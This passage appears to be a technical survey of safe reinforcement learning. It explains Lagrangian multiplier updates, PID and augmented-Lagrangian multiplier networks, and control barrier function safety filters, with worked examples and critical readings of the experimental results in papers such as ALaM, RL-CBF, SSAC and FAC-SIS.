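In the drone task, a simulated quadrotor follows a circle of radius 1 centred at a height of 1, but must stay between heights of 0.5 and 1.5. Two thirds of the circle lies outside that band, so the quadrotor cannot track it perfectly and stay safe. Reachable actor-critic (RAC), the version of the method built on SAC, finished training with no violations and tracked the circle closely wherever the limits allowed. An agent with a hand-designed barrier function also had no violations, but it only moved horizontally. Agents with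 a single multiplier or a fixed penalty earned more reward but broke the limits.

Each evaluation started the drone from only four states, all at rest inside the band. Zero violations from those four states is much weaker evidence than zero violations from states across the learned region would be.

Yu and colleagues also tested a PPO-based version on three Safety Gym tasks with 76 or 112 inputs. It had the lowest violation rate and a return similar to or better than that of the agents with hand-designed safety functions. But it had more violations early in training, which Yu and colleagues attribute to exploration near the edge of the feasible region.

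Changing the constraint doesn't make the multipliers easier to train. RAC's multiplier still collapsed in some of Li and colleagues' speed-limit runs.

### Why a multiplier overshoots

In dual ascent, the multiplier is a running total of past violations, so it reacts late. It keeps rising while the cost is above the limit, even if the cost is already falling fast.

In a small model that shows the result, the limit is 10 and the correct multiplier is 1. In each round, the multiplier changes by 0.1 times the excess cost, and the cost then falls by 2 for each unit of penalty above 1. The cost starts at 16 and the multiplier at 1. In the last two columns of the table, the penalty also includes 0.3 times the current excess.

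| Round | Penalty, dual ascent | Cost | Penalty with added term | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.00 | 16.0 | 1.00 | 16.0 |
| 1 | 1.60 | 14.8 | 3.40 | 11.2 |
| 2 | 2.08 | 12.6 | 2.08 | 9.0 |
| 3 | 2.34 | 10.0 | 1.34 | 8.4 |
| 4 | 2.34 | 7.3 | 0.97 | 8.4 |
| 5 | 2.07 | 5.1 | 0.83 | 8.8 |
| 6 | 1.58 | 4.0 | 0.81 | 9.1 |
| 7 | 0.98 | 4.0 | 0.84 | 9.5 |

With dual ascent alone, the cost returns to the limit after three rounds, but by then the multiplier is more than twice its correct value, so the cost keeps falling, to about 4. The multiplier then drops to zero, and the cost climbs back to about 14.5 by round 14. The added term responds immediately to the current excess, so the penalty is strong at first and weakens as soon as the cost falls.

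Control engineers know this remedy as PID control, for proportional, integral and derivative. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel applied it to multipliers in 2020. If $\xi_k$ is the excess cost in round k, the multiplier becomes

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\; K_P\,\xi_k + K_I\,I_k + K_D\,\partial_k\big)$$

where $I_k$ is the running total of the excess, kept at zero or above, and $\partial_k$ is the latest increase in cost, or zero if the cost fell. Dual ascent uses only the integral term. The derivative term adds pressure while the cost is still rising, before it reaches the limit.

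### Does PID control help in practice?

The evidence for PID control is mixed. In *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025, revised March 2026), Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues compared dual ascent, PID control and a fixed multiplier on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks. They used PPO with a single multiplier, two cost limits per task and ten seeds, and trained each agent for 35 million steps. To choose the fixed multiplier, they first trained agents with 25 values between 0.1 and 10.

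Dual ascent ended with an average cost within the limit in 12 of the 16 combinations of task and limit, compared with 9 each for PID control and the fixed multiplier. In PointGoal with a limit of 10, PID control ended with a cost of 27.5, while dual ascent ended with a cost of 9.1 but less than a third of the return. In PointPush with a limit of 25, PID control had a higher return and a lower cost than dual ascent. Spoor and colleagues conclude that no update rule is consistently best.

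The experiments tested PID control at only one setting, with the derivative term switched off, so they aren't a full test of the method. The results are averages over the last 5 percent of training and don't measure how much the cost swung before then. The experiments also didn't study separate multipliers for each state.

Their sweep of fixed multipliers also helps explain why λ is so hard to set. For each task, they plotted the best return against the cost. The slope of this curve is the extra return from one more unit of permitted cost, which is what an optimal multiplier measures. On PointCircle, the curve is steep up to a cost of about 20 and flatter beyond it, so a limit below 20 needs a much larger multiplier than a limit above it.

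On PointButton, the curve is nearly straight, so almost the same multiplier suits a wide range of costs, and a small error in λ can change the cost greatly. Even a fixed multiplier gave erratic results on some tasks. On HalfCheetah with a limit of 400, for example, the average cost was 284, with a standard deviation of 428 across seeds.

### Scaling the correction to the constraint

Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, also keep a single multiplier and a limit on expected total cost, but add a correction that depends on how strongly the cost responds to the policy. Let g be the excess cost and ∇g its gradient with respect to the weights of the policy network. To a first approximation, the smallest change in the weights that would bring the cost back to the limit has length

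$$\frac{g}{\lVert \nabla g \rVert}$$

An excess of 6 needs a step of length 3 if the gradient has length 2, and a step of length 12 if the gradient has length 0.5, so a steeper constraint needs a shorter step. An ordinary multiplier does the opposite. It changes the weights in proportion to λ times the gradient, so for a given λ, the change is largest where the constraint is steepest.

To correct this, CSPO adds a squared penalty on the violation and divides it by the squared length of the gradient. The multiplier that acts on the policy becomes

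$$\lambda_{\text{eff}} = \lambda + \alpha\,\frac{\max(g,\,0)}{\lVert \nabla g \rVert^2 + \epsilon}$$

where α is the fraction of the violation to remove, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. With α = 0.5, the extra term is 0.75 on the steep constraint and 12 on the flat one. Multiplied by the gradients, these give steps of 1.5 and 6, half the distance to the limit in each case.

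The extra term vanishes once the policy is within the limit, so it doesn't change which policies satisfy the optimality conditions of the original problem. Belouadah and colleagues also prove that the method comes within a given tolerance of a stationary point after a number of steps that grows at most as the inverse sixth power of the tolerance. Halving the tolerance could therefore take 64 times as many steps. The result assumes that some policy is strictly within the limit.

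The gains in return are modest. A conference poster by Belouadah and colleagues compares CSPO with the best other method on six tasks.

| Task | Return, CSPO | Return, best other | Cost, CSPO | Cost, best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,231.6 | 3,134.2 | 24.5 | 24.3 |
| Humanoid | 6,496.8 | 6,213.1 | 18.0 | 18.3 |
| Hopper | 1,692.6 | 1,559.0 | 7.1 | 20.5 |
| Point Goal | 23.8 | 23.1 | 23.7 | 24.3 |
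| Point Button | 10.1 | 9.1 | 24.4 | 24.1 |
| Car Button | 0.7 | 0.3 | 23.4 | 24.8 |

CSPO's return is 3 to 11 percent higher on the first five tasks. The poster doesn't report the spread across seeds, so some smaller differences could be noise. A multiplier network could in principle use the same scaling, but it would need a separate gradient over all the policy's weights for every state.

### What a network adds to the problem

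A multiplier network overshoots for the same reason as a single multiplier, and it also passes its errors on to neighbouring states. Gradient ascent changes the network's weights, which then change the output everywhere. For a small step size η, the multiplier of any state s′ changes by about

$$\Delta\lambda(s') = \eta \sum_s \big(F(s) - d\big)\; \nabla_w \lambda(s) \cdot \nabla_w \lambda(s')$$

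where the sum covers the states in the batch and $\nabla_w \lambda(s)$ is the gradient of the output for s with respect to the weights. The product of the two gradients measures how similar the two states are to the network.

Suppose the batch contains a dangerous state B with an excess of 6 and a safe neighbour A with an excess of −1. Both gradients have length 1, their dot product is 0.8, and η is 0.05. True dual ascent would raise λ(B) by 0.30 and lower λ(A) by 0.05. The network instead raises λ(B) by 0.05 × (6 − 0.8) = 0.26 and λ(A) by 0.05 × (−1 + 4.8) = 0.19, so the policy becomes more cautious in A even though A was already safe.

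The size of each change also depends on the lengths of the gradients. If both gradients were twice as long, every change would be four times as large for the same learning rate. Zhang and colleagues therefore argue that gradient ascent on a network's weights isn't really dual ascent. Their augmented Lagrangian multiplier network (ALaM) adds a penalty to address the delay and trains the network differently to address the distortion.

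### The augmented Lagrangian

ALaM starts from the condition F(s) ≤ 0 for every start state, where F can be a cost value, a reachability value or any similar summary of future safety. An equality is easier to combine with a squared penalty than an inequality. Zhang and colleagues therefore introduce a slack variable p(s) ≥ 0, which represents the unused room in each state, and require F(s) + p(s) = 0. The policy and the slack then minimise

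$$-J_r(\pi) + \int \lambda(s)\,\big(F(s) + p(s)\big)\,ds + \frac{\rho}{2}\int \big(F(s) + p(s)\big)^2\,ds$$

where the integrals weight states by the start distribution and ρ sets the strength of the squared penalty.

The algorithm never has to learn the slack. For a given state, the expression is a parabola in p with its lowest point at p = −λ/ρ − F, or at p = 0 if that is negative. Substituting this value gives

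$$F(s) + p(s) = \max\Big\{F(s),\; -\frac{\lambda(s)}{\rho}\Big\}$$

and the pressure on the policy to reduce F in state s is

$$\lambda_{\text{eff}}(s) = \max\{\lambda(s) + \rho F(s),\; 0\}$$

The table gives the values for a state with λ = 2 and ρ = 4.

| F | Slack p | F + p | Effective multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| −0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | 0.8 |
| −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

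The pressure triples as soon as F rises from 0 to 1, even if λ has not changed. It disappears just as quickly in a state that is well within the constraint. This response is immediate, like that of the proportional term in PID control, but it is separate for each state.

The squared penalty also removes ties between policies. In start A of the risky-action example, with a return of 4p, a cost of 3p and a limit of 1, the ordinary Lagrangian made the best policy jump between p = 0 and p = 1 around the correct multiplier of 4/3. With the squared penalty, ρ = 1 and λ = 1.3, the best policy satisfies

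$$4 = 3\,\big(1.3 + (3p - 1)\big)$$

so p is about 0.344 and the excess cost is 0.033. The update then adds 0.033 to the multiplier, which becomes exactly 4/3, and in the next round the best p is 1/3.

With the squared penalty alone (λ fixed at zero) and ρ = 5, the cost in this example would settle about 0.27 above the limit. The multiplier is still needed to remove that excess.

### Training the network by regression

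After each policy update, the multiplier should become max{λ(s) + ρF(s), 0}. The policy was just optimised against this effective multiplier, so if it is optimal for the augmented problem, it also satisfies the ordinary optimality condition with the new multiplier. Zhang and colleagues train the network by reducing the mean squared error between its output and this target. Because the loss includes both the dangerous state and its safe neighbour, a network that fits the targets will raise the multiplier at the dangerous state and lower it at the safe one.

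On the first training step, however, regression and gradient ascent are nearly the same. Wherever the target is above zero, it differs from the network's output by exactly ρF, so regression moves the weights in the direction of F times the gradient of λ, as gradient ascent does. The two methods diverge only if the target stays fixed over several steps. Zhang and colleagues take five steps per update with a learning rate of 0.00001, so the output may move only part of the way to the target. Their printed loss computes the target from the current network. If their code recomputes the target at each of the five steps, regression stays close to gradient ascent.

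The algorithm raises the penalty strength ρ during training. It computes the root mean square of max{F, −λ/ρ} over a batch, which is large if states are unsafe or if safe states still have large multipliers λ. Whenever this value exceeds 1/ρ, the algorithm increases ρ by 1 percent, up to a maximum of 5 to prevent very large gradients.

### What the convergence theorem requires

Zhang and colleagues prove that the multipliers converge weakly to an optimal solution of the dual problem, and that any weak limit point of the policies is a globally optimal safe policy. Weak convergence means that averages of the multipliers over regions of the state space converge, but the multiplier of any particular state may not.

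The proof requires the return to be a concave function of the policy, and F to be a convex function of it in every state. If F is convex and two policies are safe from some state, the policy that averages their actions must also be safe from that state. But if a robot is heading for an obstacle, it can safely steer left or right, while the average of those actions takes it straight ahead into the obstacle. F is 0 for the first two policies and positive for the third, so it isn't convex. The navigation tasks in the experiments involve going around obstacles in this way.

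For CMDPs, researchers avoid this problem by working with occupancy measures, which make return and cost linear. Zhang and colleagues say they could not extend that argument to infinitely many state-wise constraints, and that convexity is necessary for their result. ALaM's global guarantee therefore does not cover most of the problems it was tested on.

The proof also assumes that an optimal multiplier exists, which concavity and convexity don't guarantee. For example, if the reward is √a, the cost is a, and the cost limit is zero, the return is concave and the cost is convex, but no finite multiplier is optimal. The theorem includes no condition, such as the existence of a strictly safe policy, that would rule this case out.

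The analysis also assumes that each policy update finds the exact minimum and that the network represents each new multiplier function exactly. The second assumption excludes the problem that motivated ALaM, which is that a network can't change one state's multiplier without affecting those of neighbouring states. Evidence that ALaM handles this problem therefore has to come from experiments.

### Multipliers that can't fall

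In the experiments, F is a cost value, the discounted number of unsafe steps. It is never negative. With a limit of zero, the target is therefore

$$\max\{\lambda(s) + \rho F(s),\; 0\} = \lambda(s) + \rho F(s) \;\ge\; \lambda(s)$$

so an exact update can never lower a multiplier. The slack variable is also always zero, and the machinery for eliminating it has no effect.

Suppose ρ is 1 and an early policy has F = 5 in some state for ten updates. The multiplier rises by 50. If the policy then becomes safe there, F drops to 0 and the multiplier stops changing. In theory this is harmless in a feasible state, because any multiplier above an optimal one is also optimal when F can't be negative. But the multiplier then reflects how much earlier policies violated the constraint, not how much reward the policy gives up to satisfy it.

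Small errors would accumulate too. ALaM uses the higher of two cost critics' estimates, which guards against underestimating danger but tends to overestimate it. If the estimate in a safe state is 0.01 too high and ρ is 5, a thousand exact updates add 50 to the multiplier.

To prevent overly conservative policies, Zhang and colleagues relax the constraint to F(s) ≤ 0.1, which avoids the extreme case. Their printed multiplier loss doesn't include the 0.1, but presumably F − 0.1 replaces F. In a perfectly safe state, an exact update with ρ = 5 would then lower the multiplier by 0.5.

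The relaxed limit no longer requires every step to be safe. The discount factor is 0.99, and

$$0.99^{229} \approx 0.1001, \qquad 0.99^{230} \approx 0.0991$$

so a state from which a single violation is certain in 230 steps satisfies the constraint. So does a state from which the agent will be unsafe at every step, provided this begins at least 688 steps ahead.

Training on every visited state reduces the harm from the relaxed limit, because the constraint starts to apply as the violation gets closer. If the agent can still avoid the danger with 229 steps to go, it has an incentive to do so. The relaxed limit fails when the agent has to act earlier than that, or when the violation is not certain. For instance, a 10 percent chance of a single immediate unsafe step is also within the limit.

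### How ALaM performed

Zhang and colleagues combined ALaM with SAC and trained it for four million steps on each of eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five seeds. The tasks involve speed limits, reaching goals, pressing buttons and circling inside a boundary. They compared ALaM with four other Lagrangian methods on SAC: a single multiplier, a single multiplier with PID control, an adaptation of an existing augmented Lagrangian method, and FAC's multiplier network. They also tested feasible policy iteration, which needs no multipliers, and two on-policy methods.

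All the Lagrangian methods used SAC, which removes the mismatch between off-policy and on-policy methods in the original FAC study. The learning curves of the single multiplier and FAC oscillated strongly. PID control and the existing augmented method partly reduced the oscillations, but often lowered return. On the button tasks, the single multiplier and the on-policy methods severely violated the constraints, whereas FAC, PID control and feasible policy iteration became too cautious. ALaM achieved high returns and low costs on all the tasks.

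The overall comparison plots return and cost, each rescaled on every task so that the lowest average among the methods becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. ALaM has the best position on this plot and narrower confidence intervals than the other methods. But the rescaled costs only compare the methods with each other. The safest method on a task gets a cost of 0 even if it exceeds the limit, so the plot can't show whether ALaM satisfied the constraint.

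In an ablation, Zhang and colleagues kept the squared penalty but trained the network by gradient ascent instead of regression. Training oscillated more, and both return and cost were worse. This supports the regression step, even though its gradient initially points in the same direction as gradient ascent. They didn't test regression without the squared penalty, so the experiments don't fully separate the effects of the two changes. ALaM also updates its multipliers only once every 200 steps, compared with every 6 or 12 in the original FAC, and slow updates alone can reduce oscillation.

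In heat maps of the goal task, ALaM's learned multipliers are high inside obstacles. As the robot's speed increases, they fall inside obstacles, because a fast robot leaves the obstacle sooner, and rise in the surrounding area, because a fast robot needs more room to brake. In the circle task, the map is symmetrical when the robot is stationary. When the robot moves east, the high values shift to the right, especially to the lower right, where momentum and the anticlockwise turn both carry it towards the boundary. The pattern remains sensible at speeds that were rare in training. FAC's maps show no such dependence on direction.

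These maps show risk more convincingly than they show optimal multipliers. A robot that starts inside an obstacle is unsafe from its first step, so its F is at least 1 and no policy can meet the limit of 0.1. The exact multiplier would therefore be infinite at every speed. The maps instead show a finite value that is lower when the robot is leaving faster, which looks more like an accumulated estimate of F. The cost critic might produce a similar map on its own, but the figure compares only the two multiplier networks.

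### A state-dependent multiplier in traffic

*Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (Fischer, Steiner and colleagues, 2025) uses a multiplier network as one component of a driving system. The work dates from 2023, so it builds on FAC rather than the later remedies. The system's main component is model predictive control (MPC), which repeatedly plans a short trajectory, carries out the first action and plans again. To plan fast enough for driving, the controller simplifies the problem around its previous plan. This means it finds only the best trajectory near that plan and may never evaluate a different manoeuvre, such as changing lanes.

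Fischer and colleagues trained a policy with PPO to propose a new trajectory at each step, which the controller then refines. The policy's constraint uses a safety index φ, a hand-designed number that rises as another vehicle gets closer or approaches faster and is positive in unsafe states. The cost of a step is

$$c = \max\big\{\varphi(s') - \max\{\varphi(s) - \eta,\; 0\},\; -0.1\big\}$$

so a safe state must lead to another safe state, and in an unsafe state the index must fall by at least η. The floor of −0.1 stops the policy from gaining too much by being extremely cautious. But the multiplier acts on the total of future costs, so ten very safe steps can still offset a violation of 1, ignoring discounting.

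The tests took place on a simulated three-lane highway where the other vehicles never changed lanes. The table gives the share of 1,000 episodes that ended in a collision or with the car leaving the road. Vehicles started about 25 m apart in light traffic and 15 m apart in dense traffic.

| Method | Light traffic | Dense traffic | Average speed, light traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy alone | 30.8% | 54.0% | 23.1 m/s |
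| MPC alone | 62.5% | 78.8% | 24.4 m/s |
| Both combined | 21.5% | 35.3% | 24.6 m/s |

The combination failed about a third as often as MPC alone in light traffic and less than half as often in dense traffic, while staying close to the target speed of 25 m/s. Failing in more than one episode in five is still far too often for a real car. Towards the end of training, the constrained policy failed less than half as often as a PPO agent with no safety constraint. Fischer and colleagues didn't train a policy with the same safety index and a single multiplier, so the improvement could come from the index, from having any penalty, or from the state-dependent multiplier.

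## How do control barrier functions enforce a limit at each step?

When an engineer knows how actions affect safety, a program can use a control barrier function to check at each step whether the proposed action is safe enough. If it isn't, the program calculates the smallest change that makes it so. This calculation also yields a multiplier for the current state without any training, whereas a multiplier network has to learn from experience how heavily to penalise danger in each state.

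### The barrier condition

A control barrier function h gives each state a number that is zero or more on the safe set and negative outside it. (The reachability value has the opposite sign.) The system may approach the edge of the set, where h = 0, but only at a limited rate:

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h$$

The designer chooses the decay rate α, which must be positive. With α = 1 per second, h may fall at up to 10 per second when h = 10, at up to 2 per second when h = 2, and not at all when h = 0.

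To see why this keeps the system inside the set, we multiply h by $e^{\alpha t}$ and differentiate:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\big(e^{\alpha t} h\big) = e^{\alpha t}\Big(\frac{dh}{dt} + \alpha h\Big) \ge 0$$

So $e^{\alpha t}h(t)$ never falls below its starting value $h(0)$, which means $h(t) \ge e^{-\alpha t}h(0)$. If $h$ starts at zero or more, it never becomes negative. Control engineers therefore call the set of states where $h \ge 0$ forward invariant.

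Learning agents usually act in discrete steps, for which the condition is

$$h(s_{t+1}) \ge (1-\eta)\,h(s_t), \qquad 0 < \eta \le 1$$

Applying the condition repeatedly gives $h(s_t) \ge (1-\eta)^t h(s_0)$, which is again zero or more. With η = 0.3 and a starting value of 10, the next three values must be at least 7, 4.9 and 3.43. If the system starts outside the set, the same condition brings it back towards the edge. From −10, for example, the next value must be at least −7.

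### What the function has to include

The proof assumes that the agent can always satisfy the condition, so a function qualifies as a control barrier function only if every state in the safe set has at least one available action that satisfies it. The definition in *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) explicitly requires that the actuators can produce this action.

For the car that can brake at up to 5 m/s², a suitable function is the distance to the wall minus the stopping distance, h = d − v²/10. The distance falls at rate v and the speed falls at the deceleration a, so

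$$\frac{dh}{dt} = -v + \frac{v}{5}\,a$$

Under full braking this is exactly zero, which satisfies the condition wherever h is zero or more.

Distance alone (h = d) would not work, because its rate of change is −v however hard the car brakes at that moment. With α = 1, a car travelling at 20 m/s satisfies the condition until it is 20 m from the wall, but it needs 40 m to stop. Overestimating the brakes causes a similar failure. The function d − v²/20 would suit a car that can brake at 10 m/s². At 10 m/s and 6 m from the wall, its value is 1, which looks safe, but the condition requires a deceleration of 9 m/s², which is more than this car can manage.

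### The smallest correction

In many mechanical systems, the rate at which the state changes is a linear function of the action. The barrier condition then takes the form b·a ≥ c, where b and c depend on the state. Suppose the policy proposes an action a₀. The filter looks for the closest action that satisfies the condition:

$$\min_a\; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert a - a_0 \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad b \cdot a \ge c$$

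The Lagrangian is ½‖a − a₀‖² − λ(b·a − c). Setting its derivative with respect to a to zero gives a = a₀ + λb. If a₀ already satisfies the condition, λ is zero and the action stays as it is. Otherwise the corrected action satisfies it exactly, so b·a₀ + λ‖b‖² = c. Together, these two cases give

$$\lambda = \frac{\max(0,\; c - b \cdot a_0)}{\lVert b \rVert^2}, \qquad a = a_0 + \lambda b$$

For the car with α = 1, b is v/5 and c is v − h. At 10 m/s and 12 m from the wall, h = 2, b = 2 and c = 8. If the policy proposes no braking, the multiplier is 8/4 = 2 and the corrected deceleration is 0 + 2 × 2 = 4 m/s². The table gives the result at other distances for the same speed and proposal.

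| Distance | h | c | Multiplier | Corrected deceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 m | 15 | −5 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 m | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 15 m | 5 | 5 | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| 12 m | 2 | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| 10 m | 0 | 10 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 9 m | −1 | 11 | 2.75 | 5.5 (beyond the limit of 5) |

Like the output of a multiplier network, this multiplier depends on the state, and it is zero wherever the proposed action already satisfies the condition. However, it measures how much the filter has to alter the proposal, not how much reward the agent gives up. At 12 m, raising c from 8 to 8.1 raises the objective, half the squared change to the action, from 8 to about 8.2. This rate of 2 per unit of c is the multiplier. It also depends on the proposal. If the policy had proposed a deceleration of 3, the multiplier at 12 m would be only 0.5.

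The state in the last row is outside the feasible region. The formula still gives a finite multiplier there because it leaves out the brake limit. With that limit included, no action meets the condition and no finite multiplier is optimal, as at an infeasible state in FAC.

The decay rate α determines how early the filter acts. If a car is coasting toward a wall at 10 m/s, the filter starts braking 30 m away with α = 0.5, 20 m away with α = 1 and 15 m away with α = 2. All three settings keep the car safe in theory, but a higher rate leaves less room for error.

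Making the smallest correction at each step can prevent a system from completing its task. Suppose a robot's goal lies directly behind a round pillar and the policy always chooses to drive straight towards the goal. The filter slows the robot down but never turns it, because turning would change the action more than necessary. The robot creeps up to the pillar and stays there, safe but unable to reach the goal. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) characterises such unwanted resting points, as well as cases where a filter makes the system circle forever or drift away without limit.

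### A filter with a partly learned model

*End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks* (Cheng, Orosz and colleagues, 2019) places a filter of this kind between a learning policy and the system it controls. The method, RL-CBF, starts with a rough model of how actions change the state. It learns the model's error with a Gaussian process, a statistical method that gives both an estimate and its uncertainty. The filter then subtracts a margin for that uncertainty from the predicted value of h at the next step. If the prediction is 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the margin is two standard deviations, the filter uses 0.6.

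If the actuators can't satisfy the condition, the filter allows a shortfall ε but gives it a very large penalty weight, such as 10¹². Cheng and colleagues prove that if the shortfall never exceeds ε in the enlarged set where h is at least −ε/η, the system stays in that set. With ε = 0.1 and η = 0.5, h can therefore fall to −0.2. Whether this is acceptable depends on what h measures. For the braking car, −0.2 means the car has 20 cm less than it needs to stop and will hit the wall at about 1.4 m/s.

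A filter alone doesn't improve the policy. If the policy proposes driving into an obstacle and the filter steers the car around it, an ordinary update still uses the proposed action, not the one the car took. RL-CBF therefore trains a second network to reproduce past corrections and adds its output to the policy's proposal before filtering.

Cheng and colleagues tested the method on two simulated tasks, running two learning algorithms with and without the filter. In the first task, a pendulum had to stay within 1 radian of upright, and the initial model overestimated its mass and length by 40 percent. The pendulum never left this range during training when the filter was on, but went far outside it otherwise. By the end, the filter was making no corrections. In the second task, the agent drove the fourth of five cars in a line and had to keep at least 2 m from its neighbours. It always did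 so with the filter, but almost every trial without the filter ended in a collision. One of the algorithms never learned to drive efficiently but still kept a safe distance with the filter, so safety didn't depend on successful learning.

The proof supports a weaker guarantee than the theorem states. The theorem gives a probability of 1 − δ that the system stays in the safe set, but the proof relies on an interval that contains the true dynamics with that probability at a single state. As with a stagewise chance constraint, the risk adds up over a run, so the confidence for a whole run could be well below the 95 percent that two standard deviations give at one state.

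The method also requires a valid barrier function in advance, which Cheng and colleagues call a significant assumption. Their version allows only barrier functions that are linear in the state. Zhao and colleagues write in their survey that the method has limited use on general nonlinear systems with many state variables, because it needs a partly known model and a well-calibrated Gaussian process.

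### The condition as a training constraint

Instead of correcting actions, an algorithm can train the policy to satisfy the barrier condition itself. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Model-based Constrained Reinforcement Learning using Generalized Control Barrier Function*, did this for a car crossing a busy intersection. Steering and acceleration affect distance only after a delay, so their condition compares states m steps apart:

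$$h(s_{t+m}) \ge (1-\alpha)^m\, h(s_t)$$

Here m is the number of steps before an action affects h. If the first m states are safe, every later state is too, because each comes m steps after a safe one. With the paper's settings of m = 3 and α = 0.3, a car with 10 metres to spare must still have at least 3.43 metres three steps later.

A condition that looks m steps ahead must still account for the stopping distance. Suppose the braking car uses h = d with steps of a tenth of a second, m = 2 and α = 0.3. At 10 m/s it covers 2 m in two steps, so the condition d − 2 ≥ 0.49d lets it coast until it is about 4 m from the wall, which is too late to stop. Only a much lower α, chosen to suit the car's brakes, would make it brake in time.

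The algorithm simulates m steps with a model of the traffic and solves for its multipliers again at every policy update, so it doesn't need a multiplier network. A very strict condition often leaves no acceptable update, so an adaptive version loosens the condition by raising α when predicted violations are large. The table gives averages during training, where the violation is the total shortfall in squared safety distance per episode.

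| Method | Violation | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier condition, adaptive α | 0.169 | −1.05 |
| Barrier condition, fixed α | 0.374 | −0.77 |
| Model-based, separate limit on each of 10 steps | 0.493 | −0.79 |
| Constrained Policy Optimization, no model | 0.646 | −0.74 |

The paper claims that the adaptive version had up to four times fewer violations than the method without a model. The adaptive version had about two thirds fewer violations than the other model-based method, but it also had the lowest return.

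### Energy functions and multiplier networks

Safe set actor-critic (SSAC) combines a similar condition with FAC's multiplier network and doesn't need a model. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, use an energy function φ, which is zero or less in safe states, and require

$$\varphi(s') < \max\{\varphi(s) - \eta,\; 0\}$$

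This is the condition behind the safety index in Fischer and colleagues' highway system. Inside the safe set, it is looser than a typical barrier condition because it lets φ jump from −5 to −0.1 in one step. Outside the set, it requires a fixed decrease instead of a proportional one. With η = 0.1, a system at φ = 1 returns to the safe set in about ten steps.

For avoiding obstacles, the energy function is

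$$\varphi = \sigma + d_{\min}^{\,n} - d^{\,n} - k\,\dot d$$

where d is the distance to the obstacle, $\dot d$ is its rate of change, $d_{\min}$ is the smallest safe distance, and σ, n and k are positive numbers. Take σ = 0.3, n = 2, k = 1 and $d_{\min}$ = 1. An agent at rest 2 m away has φ = 0.3 + 1 − 4 = −2.7. If it is approaching at 4 m/s, φ is 1.3, so the state already counts as dangerous at twice the minimum distance.

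SSAC trains a network to predict φ(s′) − max{φ(s) − η, 0} for each action. The agent can calculate this quantity from recorded distances and speeds, so the network learns that an action is dangerous before any collision occurs. With only a cost of 1 per unsafe step, the network could not learn this until the agent had taken unsafe steps.

The one-step condition also avoids FAC's problem with forks, where the penalty applied in a state where the agent had no choice. In SSAC, each state's constraint concerns only the action taken there, so the penalty applies where the agent can respond to it. In effect, each state has its own set of permitted actions, which gives an ordinary Markov decision process with fewer actions, in which a single policy can be optimal from every state. However, SSAC's training losses average over the policy's random actions, so a very safe action can still offset an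 unsafe one in the same state.

Ma and colleagues prove convergence to a locally optimal policy. They explain that the multipliers must learn more slowly than the policy, but the condition they print reverses the two speeds. Their later work on learned energy functions states it correctly.

On four Safety Gym tasks with five seeds each, SSAC had a few violations early in training, but its final policies had none. Constrained Policy Optimization and the Lagrangian versions of TRPO and PPO, all with a limit of zero, continued to violate constraints at a low rate. SSAC earned less reward, partly because some of the other agents drove straight through hazards. In a driving simulation, about 0.5 percent of SSAC's steps had a cost, which Ma and colleagues attribute to other vehicles running into the car after it had stopped.

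These results depend on a good energy function. Ma and colleagues chose its parameters σ, n and k by a published rule that ensures every state has a permitted action. Without such a rule, the designer has to find suitable values by trial and error or learn them.

### Learning the barrier with the policy

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Joint Synthesis of Safety Certificate and Safe Control Policy*, learn σ, n and k at the same time as the policy and the multiplier network. Their method, FAC-SIS, adjusts these numbers to reduce the average violation of the energy condition,

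$$J(\varphi) = \mathbb{E}_s\big[\max\{\varphi(s') - \max\{\varphi(s) - \eta,\, 0\},\; 0\}\big]$$

under the best safe policy. The multipliers indicate where φ needs to change, because they rise to their cap, $\lambda_{\max}$, in states without a permitted action. If the cap is higher than every finite multiplier, the Lagrangian at the optimal policy and multipliers equals $\lambda_{\max} J(\varphi)$ plus a constant. A single objective can therefore train all three parts. The policy learns fastest, then the multiplier network, then the energy function, and under this ordering Ma and colleagues prove convergence to a local optimum. *Synthesize Efficient Safety Certificates for Learning-Based Safe Control using Magnitude Regularization* (2022) uses the same order.

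The loss alone can't ensure that φ distinguishes safe states from unsafe ones. A constant φ of −1 would never violate the condition, even during a collision. The fixed formula prevents this because it makes φ positive whenever the agent is closer than $d_{\min}$ and not moving away. Ma and colleagues suggest that future work could replace the formula with a neural network, but the network would need some other protection against this trivial solution.

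FAC-SIS was the only method to reach zero violations on every task, though this lowered its reward on the goal-reaching tasks. The comparison included versions of FAC with fixed energy functions. The version that used distance alone had the worst safety of all the methods, and the one with a hand-designed function still had violations on tasks with larger obstacles.

In a simple collision-avoidance task, they also compared the learned safe set with the largest possible one, which they computed numerically for three headings. The hand-designed function had included states from which a collision was unavoidable. The learned function excluded them, but its safe set was smaller than the largest possible one. This is good evidence for the method on a problem small enough to check numerically.

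### Does the policy still need the filter after training?

A filter that runs after deployment needs accurate state estimates and takes computing time at every step. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, tested whether a policy can learn enough from a filter during training to do without it later. During training, the filter corrects each proposed action, and the policy also receives a penalty:

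$$r_{\text{cbf}} = \min(b \cdot a_0 - c,\; 0) + e^{-\lVert a_0 - a \rVert^2/\sigma^2} - 1$$

The first term is the shortfall in the barrier condition, which equals −λ‖b‖² in the filter's formula. For the braking car at 12 m with no proposed braking, this term is −8. The other terms add a penalty of at most 1 that grows with the size of the correction.

Their filter uses the continuous-time condition in a simulator that moves in steps of length Δt. For a system whose velocity is the action, they prove that

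$$h(s_k) \ge (1-\alpha\Delta t)^k\, h(s_0) - \frac{\mu}{\alpha\Delta t}$$

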